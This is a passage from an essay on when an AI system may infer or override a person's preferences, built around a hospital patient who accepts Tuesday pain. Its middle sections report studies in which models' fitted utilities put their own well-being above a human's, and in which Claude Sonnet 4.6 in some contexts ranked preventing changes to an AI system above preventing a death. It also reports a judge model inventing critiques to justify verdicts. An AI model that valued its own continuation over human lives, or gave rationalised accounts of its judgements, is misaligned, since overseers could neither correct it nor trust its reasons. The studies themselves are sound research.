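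Ordinary reward models and language-model judges mostly picked the better answer between 40% and 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. The models were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. Zhang and colleagues report a 27% gap in accuracy between judging with model-written rubrics and with the experts' rubrics, and more computation didn't close it.

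Poor criteria can be worse than none. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a small model trained to write and use rubrics scored 56.49% on the test RewardBench 2 without rubrics, but 51.33% with rubrics it wrote itself.

All these systems judge answers to requests, and a request usually indicates what a good answer should contain. The patient never made a request specifying how much Tuesday's pain should count. A model will therefore probably have more trouble writing good criteria for her preferences than for a walking tour.

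### A checker trained on the same preferences

DeepSeek-GRM's training reward depends only on whether its final scores match the recorded preferences. If the hospital trained a similar model on the patient's bookings, the model might use the principle that pain on a Tuesday doesn't matter. It might instead use the principle that pain matters equally every day, but a lift from a relative makes up for half an hour of it. Both principles lead the model to prefer Tuesday's thirty minutes of pain over Wednesday's ten, so in nine weeks out of ten either one earns a reward of 1. If the model later cites the first principle to support her choice of Tuesdays, it adds no evidence beyond her bookings.

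More elaborate versions have the same limitation. *C2* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to use rubrics from choices between two answers alone, so nobody has to write any rubrics. An eight-billion-parameter version averaged 78.5% on four tests, as good as a version that got its rubrics from a model four times larger. But if the people who made the choices shared a bad reason for them, the method has no independent way to learn that the reason was bad.

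The circularity is a matter of degree. A checker that learned from a thousand other patients how much a minute of pain matters has evidence that isn't in this patient's bookings, so it can reasonably flag the difference in her Tuesdays as needing an explanation. It would be more independent if it used medical notes, patients' reports of how much each session hurt, or criteria that doctors wrote before looking at anyone's bookings. Each of these could conflict with the fit, which is necessary for a check to be useful.

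Written reasons can also be rationalisations. Zhang and colleagues warn that models which explain their judgements in free form often invent criticisms to support a biased verdict. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when training DeepSeek-GRM. When the starting model kept failing on a question, they told it which answer was best and asked it for principles and a critique. The model sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, particularly on reasoning problems. It didn't need to work out which answer was better, so its explanation was poor evidence of why that answer was better.

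People do this too. If a nurse asks a patient why she books Tuesdays, the patient may say that her sister gives her a lift, because it sounds sensible, when she has just been accepting the default. The nurse can test this explanation in a week when the sister is away. If the lift is the reason, the patient should choose a ten-minute session on Wednesday over a thirty-minute one on Tuesday by odds of 81 to 1. If she still books Tuesday, the lift probably wasn't her reason, even though it would have been a good one. This test distinguishes the lift from indifference exactly as well as the hour-long session did, with half as much pain.

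Passing the test would show that the car explains her bookings, but neither that result nor a fluent explanation would show whether the car is worth half an hour of pain each week.

### The checker's own preferences

If a language model judges whether a patient's preferences are reasonable, what the model itself tends to favour matters. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each model pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B".

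They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = N((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where N gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This is a close relative of the logit choice model, but it lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes.

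The fitted functions predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the stamp collector's. Larger models also rated gambles closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

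Some of these increasingly coherent preferences were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted the utility of saving *N* lives as *a* ln *N* + *b*, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. They then used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives one atheist life. They also implied that GPT-4o's own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American. The model may deny that it values people from one country over another when it is asked directly.

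The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to small errors. If two countries have the same a, a tenfold exchange rate requires their b values to differ by only 2.3a. But if the rates are even roughly right, GPT-4o is a real example of what the patient's case illustrates, because its choices nearly satisfy the axioms while treating nationality as if it made a death more or less bad. Parfit's altruist makes a similar distinction by ignoring anyone more than a mile away.

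Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace such utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, they gave a language model six profiles based on American census data and had it vote as each person would. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome as often as the simulated citizens did. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its fitted political views moved away from the cluster where most models lie.

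This shows that developers can change a model's choices in a way that carries over to new questions, but not that the new choices are more reasonable. A real citizens' assembly hears evidence and argues before it votes. The simulation only assigned profiles and collected votes, which were a language model's predictions of what people with those profiles would say.

A checker trained this way would present majority taste as reason. It would flag a patient's refusal of sedation for religious reasons as suspect, since most patients accept it. It would probably rate putting off a painful session as reasonable, even though waiting will make it worse, since many people do that. If many people with different backgrounds think about a case separately and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence, because they may have noticed a good reason. But the hospital would learn more by asking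 them for that reason, because a nurse can then consider whether it applies to this patient.

### Rewording the question

If Mazeika and colleagues measured lasting preferences, their results should hold when the questions are reworded. They tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it with questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of unrelated software work. The fitted utilities stayed very similar across these changes.

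Adding a neutral answer made more difference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives in different countries equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint, and ranked countries only when it didn't. Mazeika and colleagues had argued that models express indifference by always answering "A" or always "B", a pattern that cancels out when results are averaged over both orders of the options. But a model could also break ties by always choosing the same option, whatever the order, just as a person who is indifferent between two cups might always take the blue one. That habit could explain a ranking of single lives, but it couldn't easily explain choosing one life over several.

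Neutral answers are common in other tests too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences directly and included the options "equal preference" and "depends". The models chose one of these two options between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A fit to forced choices leaves out all such answers.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. Changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons between two contexts. For one of the models, paraphrasing the questions had a significant effect in 10% of tests, and varying the randomness of its answers had one in 5%,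 about the rate expected from chance alone at the usual significance threshold.

They also repeated part of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were almost the same in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96. For example, nearly all the models' choices put saving a life above receiving money. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and the changes were largest for human lives, animals and the model's own survival. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing changes to an AI system ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. This was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

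For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times larger in one context than in another. This figure depends on setting the utility of "no change" to zero, and ratios become erratic when either utility is close to zero. The exchange rate between money and human lives is easier to interpret, and it typically varied by a factor of 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues don't claim to know whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to read.

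Several other studies suggest that a single utility function describes these models badly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than any one does, just as several groups of patients would explain the hospital's pooled comparisons better than one careless patient. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether the difference between a model's prices for two offers equals the compensation it sets for taking the worse one, as it should, and the models' answers failed this test. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) collected 39,975 decisions about high-stakes actions and found that models' decisions often changed when the wording changed but the logical content didn't.

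Even a stable ranking may have little to do with what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices on subjects such as policies and whose lives to save. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

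The judges, who were also language models and didn't know which outcome was at stake, preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The writing models could do better when urged to make an effort, and the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes shouldn't count as evidence that the outcomes motivate a model.

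A model can give useful advice about an outcome without being motivated by it, so a lack of motivation is less of a problem for a checker than the effect of context. If a model calls the patient's Tuesdays reasonable in a letter to her and unreasonable in a note to her doctor, the hospital can't rely on either verdict. The hospital could ask for a verdict in several contexts and have a nurse review the cases where the verdicts differ. The nurse should also review some cases where they agree, because a model can give the same bad reason in every context.

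## When may an inferred preference be set aside?

Suppose the hospital has checked the inferred reward function and it matches the patient's preferences. She is well informed, and she really doesn't mind, in advance, pain that she will feel on a Tuesday. She now asks the program for an hour of pain on Tuesday instead of ten minutes on Wednesday.

The program could satisfy the preference by booking the hour. It could question the preference by reminding her how the last long session felt and asking whether she is sure. It could decline to help and leave her to book at the front desk. Or it could act against the preference by booking Wednesday or hiding the longer session.

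Each of these responses needs a stronger justification than the one before. Her request is normally enough to justify booking the hour if doing so burdens nobody else. A question takes a minute of her time, so a suspicion that she has overlooked something is enough to justify asking. Declining withholds help that she asked for, so the hospital needs a reason not to take part, such as its own duty not to cause needless pain. She can still get the hour at the desk, but if the staff there also refuse, declining amounts to acting against her. Acting against her takes the decision away from her, so the hospital has to be right about what would be better for her and entitled to impose it.

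A calculation that counts only pain leaves out the entitlement. If Tuesday's pain matters despite her indifference, overriding her spares her fifty minutes of pain. Otherwise, it adds ten minutes that she does mind. A program that minimised expected pain would therefore override her whenever it estimated more than a one-in-six chance that her indifference was a mistake. Few people would let a nurse override their choice on little more than a one-in-six chance that they were wrong.

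Economists and philosophers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether a preference should count when we measure a person's welfare or add up the welfare of many people. Excluding a preference for those purposes does not by itself entitle anyone to override it.

### False beliefs and careless reasoning

The economist John Harsanyi defended preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good for that person. But he also wrote, in his essay for Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), that it would be absurd if we were as obliged to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. To hold both views, he distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are those they would have if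 they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. If he knew the facts, he would want A. A doctor who recommends A therefore serves Ron's own aim of getting well. Even so, she should tell him the facts and let him choose, because a false belief she can correct doesn't justify secretly swapping his pills.

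Harsanyi discusses the harder case of an addict who decides after careful reflection that he wants to stop, but who seldom has the willpower to resist. Harsanyi counts this decision as the addict's informed preference, especially if the addict seeks medical help, but would equally accept a careful decision to continue. He also mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. A program that had learned from ordinary patients might easily have classified Freud's refusal as a mistake.

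Harsanyi's test seems to correct either too little or too much. If it only supplies facts and logic, the patient's indifference to Tuesday's pain will remain. If it also removes the influence of strong emotions, someone has to decide which states of mind are fit for choosing. Harsanyi goes further and dismisses the compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing as "spurious", although the hand-washer may know every relevant fact. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, asks whether a theory can be just if it endangers personal freedom by excluding choices that seem rash or excited.

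*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, followed to their conclusion, support using happiness instead. Part of the argument is that summing informed preferences double-counts welfare when people are altruistic. If a nurse wants her patients to do well purely for their sake, the sum counts their welfare once through their own preferences and again through hers.

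The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to assess welfare without relying on true preferences. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another if she never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If the patient books whichever day the page offers by default, her choices conflict and the method can't rank the days. An economist may discard some choices to get a ranking, but only with evidence that she misunderstood her options when making them, for example because she misread the page. This caution is a strength, but someone still has to decide what counts as misunderstanding, and if a patient understands the page and always books the hour, the method will rank the hour as better for her.

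### The inner rational agent

Harsanyi's test assumes that there is something a person would prefer if she made no mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt this. They use "preference purification" to mean economists' practice of treating inconsistent choices as errors and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, this treats each of us as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell explains our mistakes, but nobody has explained the psychology of the agent inside.

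In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and said what they would sell it for, and their median price was $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice of going home with the mug or the money. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

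In another experiment, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most workers were hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, whatever time it would arrive. One possible explanation is that hunger makes the satisfying properties of a Mars bar more vivid. But we can't infer from this that a worker really prefers the apple, because someone with perfect attention, information and self-control could still prefer either.

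Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", rely on this kind of agent. They say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that when people have no stable preference, the nudger has no such judgement to consult.

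Machine-learning researchers similarly divide a person into a reward function and a planner that introduces mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many such divisions fit the same behaviour. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no correct division to find. An assistant that changed a worker's order from a Mars bar to an apple would then be choosing a snack for him and presenting it as what he preferred.

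One reply is that some choices are plainly mistakes, as Infante and colleagues themselves accept. When energy companies sell an identical product on complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made an error by a standard that he surely shares. Another reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of purification, but as a way to measure welfare, and has serious reservations about nudging. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it criticises.

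*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner agent if we understand rationality structurally, by asking which preferences would fit together without supposing that some process inside the person produces them. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology. But a student's two prices for the mug would fit together if both were $3.12, both were $7.12, or both were any amount between, so coherence alone doesn't determine which price to respect.

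Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful but asks how welfare economics can remain anti-paternalist when people's choices reveal no single set of preferences. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden answers by replacing utilitarianism with contractarianism, which justifies rules by what each person could agree to. Economists then no longer have to advise a planner on how to maximise everyone's welfare.

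None of this helps with the patient, though. She wants Tuesday's hour however the page presents it, so there is no inconsistency to purify.

### Wanting other people to suffer

Suppose another patient asks the program for the earliest slot every week. He has no medical need for it, but he wants to keep it from a former colleague who does, so that the colleague stays in pain longer. He is calm and well informed, so this is a true preference in Harsanyi's sense.

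Harsanyi's theory added up people's preferences to decide what would be best for society, but he left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that goodwill and human sympathy are the basis of our obligations to other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. A spiteful man still belongs to the moral community, in Harsanyi's phrase, but "not with his whole personality". The philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. He defended removing objectionable preferences before adding up the rest, as well as using rights to block bad results afterwards.

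It isn't obvious which preferences about other people's lives should be excluded. In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams imagine Mr A, who doesn't want to read a book but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. A may be sincerely worried about B's morals and bear her no ill will, so a rule that excludes only malice would let his preference count against her freedom. Excluding every preference about how other people live would also exclude a parent's hopes for a child. Harsanyi noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without offering a clear criterion, and thought that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward.

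The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart rejected the exclusion of malicious preferences. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others are being tortured and enjoys the thought. Since nobody is suffering, Smart couldn't see what was bad about the enjoyment. On his view, we object to malice because of the harm it usually does. To hold instead that malice is bad in itself, we need a moral standard that doesn't come from anyone's preferences. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, concludes that Harsanyi's reliance on preferences gives us a very defective morality, and that comparisons of well-being need a foundation that isn't subjective.

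Giving the slot to the colleague protects the colleague, so the hospital can act against the spiteful man's preference without deciding whether it is irrational or bad for him. The hospital needs to set aside only the part of the preference that concerns the colleague. The man should still get the treatment he needs, at a time that suits him.

### Learning to want less

People can also want too little. Jon Elster's essay "Sour grapes", in the same collection, is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that utilitarians have no good reason to count the fox's indifference as evidence that the fox is better off without the grapes. Writing about poverty, Sen similarly argued that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivations that a luckier person would protest against. Martha Nussbaum described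 malnourished women in rural India who had not seen their condition as unfair until a public programme told them about nutrition and their rights.

A man who grew up without access to painkillers may never ask for one at the hospital. A program that fits a reward function to his choices could infer that he places little value on pain relief and give the painkillers to patients who ask for them, so that his past deprivation leads to more of it.

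Harsanyi's test may not reveal the problem, because the man could know exactly what painkillers do and still feel that they are not for people like him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences that adapt to an oppressive environment are no better informed than before, and that an assistant that simply satisfies whatever someone currently wants risks manipulating what they want. Giving weight to his past and future selves doesn't avoid the difficulty, since someone has to choose the weights.

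The best objection is that adaptation is common and often sensible. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted to what is possible, but it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really love it. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning and from deliberately shaping one's character. Learning usually lasts, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change. This suggests that the hospital could test the man's preference by routinely offering painkillers and seeing whether he keeps refusing them.

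Serene Khader worries about a narrower set of adaptive preferences, those that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions and after reflection. She also warns that some supposedly adaptive preferences are reasonable bargains. A woman may eat less than her husband because she depends on his goodwill, even though she knows she needs more food. If an aid worker overrode her choice, she might lose his support. Khader therefore recommends working out better options with the people concerned. In terms of the four responses, adaptation is a good reason to question a preference and improve the alternatives, but not usually to act against the preference.

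### Preferences as products of social norms

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) implies that almost all preferences come from a person's surroundings. It proposes that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. On this theory, a person facing a decision in effect asks herself what someone like her would do in these circumstances, and her culture and experience supply the answer. If she thinks of herself as someone who likes rock music, that thought is also a completed pattern, drawn from her memories and the groups she belongs to, rather than a report of a utility that existed beforehand.

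Rational choice is then one norm among others. Economists and engineers learn to list their options, estimate the consequences and pick the best, and their colleagues penalise those who don't. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who learn differently, make excellent hunting bows, but researchers found they didn't understand some of the design trade-offs, and most explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

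Leibo and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, and so can't explain someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later. This is a little unfair, because designers could include the listener's age or recent experience in the state. But they would have to know in advance what changes people's tastes, and the theory implies that nearly anything in a person's social life could change them.

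They claim that their theory explains everything rational-choice theories explain, with fewer assumptions. This is hard to assess, because a network that can learn to complete any pattern can match any behaviour, just as a planner that ignores rewards can. To be testable, the theory would need to predict which patterns people won't complete. It is more useful here as a warning that some choices may come from neither a stable taste nor a mistake. For example, a patient may book Tuesdays because her mother always did.

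Even if the theory is true, it doesn't settle what the hospital should do. A preference that came from a norm can still have value, as people's attachments to their religion and language do. Leibo and colleagues also argue that people use "irrational" to mean, roughly, out of line with the standards their community enforces. On this account, the nurse who calls the patient irrational is describing the standards of the nurse's community, which doesn't by itself give the patient a reason to change the preference.

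### The case against paternalism

That leaves preferences like hers, which involve no false belief, no malice and no obvious deprivation, but which seem to have no reason in their favour. Parfit's followers and Hume's will keep disagreeing about whether she has a reason to avoid Tuesday's pain. Meanwhile, the hospital has to choose a policy, and if it overrides her preference, it will be imposing one side's view.

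An observer who can find no reason for a preference has only weak evidence that there is none, especially if the preference is unusual and the observer has power over the person who holds it. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described enslaved people's desire to run away as a mental illness, which he named drapetomania. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. In both cases the doctors failed to see that people had excellent reasons for what they wanted.

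This problem is worse in one respect when a program makes the decision, because a rule in the booking software applies to every patient at once, and patients may never learn that it hid a session from them. A nurse with odd views about pain affects only her own patients, who can complain to another nurse.

Harsanyi gives another reason for restraint. He thought that people value free choice for its own sake, and his 1982 essay gives it a "procedural utility", V. Suppose the best available action would produce an outcome worth W*, and the one a person prefers would produce only W**. He considers her choice equally permissible if

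W** + V ≥ W*

He was defending people's freedom to read a novel when they could be helping the poor, but the same reasoning applies to the patient. If Tuesday's pain matters, the hour is worse by fifty minutes of pain, and overriding her is justified only if deciding for herself matters less than avoiding those fifty minutes. Many opponents of paternalism would say that this still concedes too much, because the right to decide can't be weighed against minutes of pain, however high the stakes.

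Thaler and Sunstein answer that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers will eat more of it. If they have no firm preferences, the director can't just give them what they would have chosen anyway, so she might as well display the healthy food there. The hospital's page likewise has to list the sessions in some order, but the fact that this order influences patients doesn't entitle the hospital to use that influence however it likes. It can put the length beside each session and list the shortest first, which helps a careless patient and delays a determined one by a few seconds, but the same reasoning doesn't justify hiding the hour-long session.

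The case against paternalism is weakest when people ask for protection from themselves. Harsanyi's addict wants his doctor to refuse him the drug, and a doctor who refuses is following the addict's considered decision. Parfit's original hedonist, who starts to mind the pain at midnight, might ask the program on a Wednesday to stop him from booking any more long Tuesdays. If he then protests on Monday, the program has at least as much reason to keep to his earlier instruction as to drop it. This argument does not extend to the patient, who has not asked for such protection.

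### From instructions to values

If preferences sometimes shouldn't guide an assistant, something else has to. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possible targets in 2020: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. They differ most when a request is odd or harmful. The table applies each target to three people, starting with Rawls's grass counter, who asks for a map of nearby lawns:

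| The assistant follows | Grass counter | Patient who wants Tuesday's hour | Patient who wants his colleague to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sends the map | Books it | Books the early slot |
| Intentions | Picks well-trimmed lawns | Books it | Makes sure the colleague waits |
| Revealed preferences | Suggests more lawns | Looks for even longer Tuesdays if they spare her other pain | Keeps delaying the colleague |
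| Informed preferences | Sends the map | Books it if she is still indifferent | Delays the colleague if he still wants that |
| Interests | Sends the map unless counting is ruining his life | Books Wednesday | Might still delay the colleague |
| Values | Depends on the principles | Depends on the principles | Refuses on almost any principles |

Gabriel objects to instructions because a system can follow them too literally and cause disaster, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions are better, but people can intend harm or be badly misinformed. Revealed preferences include ones that harm the person, interfere in other people's lives or reflect a lifetime of low expectations. Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but as Hume saw, a person with full information and good reasoning could still have any goal.

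Some philosophers would add that a rational goal must be worth having. Gabriel gives the example of a life spent counting grass, which they would criticise if it came at the expense of health and relationships. He thinks this standard is too contested to guide AI systems. There is more agreement about people's interests, such as health, security, education and friendship. But being in someone's interest doesn't make an action permissible, because stealing might be in their interest too.

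Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. This lets an assistant follow someone's wishes within limits, for instance by helping with anything that doesn't harm others. To settle whose values to use, he looks for principles that people with different moralities could each accept for their own reasons. He doesn't think anyone should find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because reasonable people would reject it and then have its values imposed on them.

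### Standards that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the goal of having an AI system do "what it morally ought to do" is too abstract to put into practice. They argue that the system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, whatever its passenger prefers. On this view, preferences are still important evidence, but they are no longer what the system should be aligned with.

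They point out that developers already work this way without describing it that way. Developers usually ask the people who compare a language model's answers to judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy, and the two can differ. For example, most users might say that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. That would count in the model's favour if the aim were to satisfy users' preferences, but copyright holders might reasonably have a veto if the aim is an acceptable standard for such models.

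Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI assistant should act like a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and lets those values change without steering them. It also cares about other people, so it may try to dissuade someone who wants to cause harm in anger, and may refuse to harm others directly if asked.

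An assistant's power may also affect how much freedom it should give its user. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, see little wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only the owner. They would not let one person's preferences direct a system that could shape humanity's whole future, and they note that humanity as a whole includes sadists.

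The ideal handles the grass counter well. His assistant sends the map without having to decide whether counting is worthwhile, though it might mention that he is about to miss a friend's birthday. The ideal also handles the spiteful patient easily, because a hospital booking system's role includes treating everyone in the queue fairly.

The patient who wants an hour of pain on Tuesday is a harder case, because parts of the ideal conflict. An assistant that respects her autonomy will book the hour, but one that looks to her deeper values may hesitate if she wants to avoid pain on every other day. Her request also affects the nurse, who would have to spend an hour causing pain when ten minutes would do. A personal assistant could reasonably check with her once and then send the request. The hospital could just as reasonably decline it under a rule that staff give the least painful effective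 treatment, since such a rule limits only what the hospital does to patients and not what they may want.

The quality of role-based standards depends on the agreement behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that social norms can be oppressive, and that if most of the people who judge a model's answers are insensitive to some form of discrimination, the model will be too. They suggest giving more weight to those whom a harm affects most. Where reaching actual agreement would take too much time or too many resources, they would use standards that people would accept hypothetically. They want these standards to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

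This requirement raises the disagreement about reasons again. Suppose the hospital's patients vote that nobody may book an hour of pain if ten minutes would be enough. The patient objects that the rule makes her suffer on Wednesdays to spare her pain on Tuesdays, which she doesn't mind. A follower of Hume would find this objection reasonable, but Parfit would say that she has every reason to welcome the rule.
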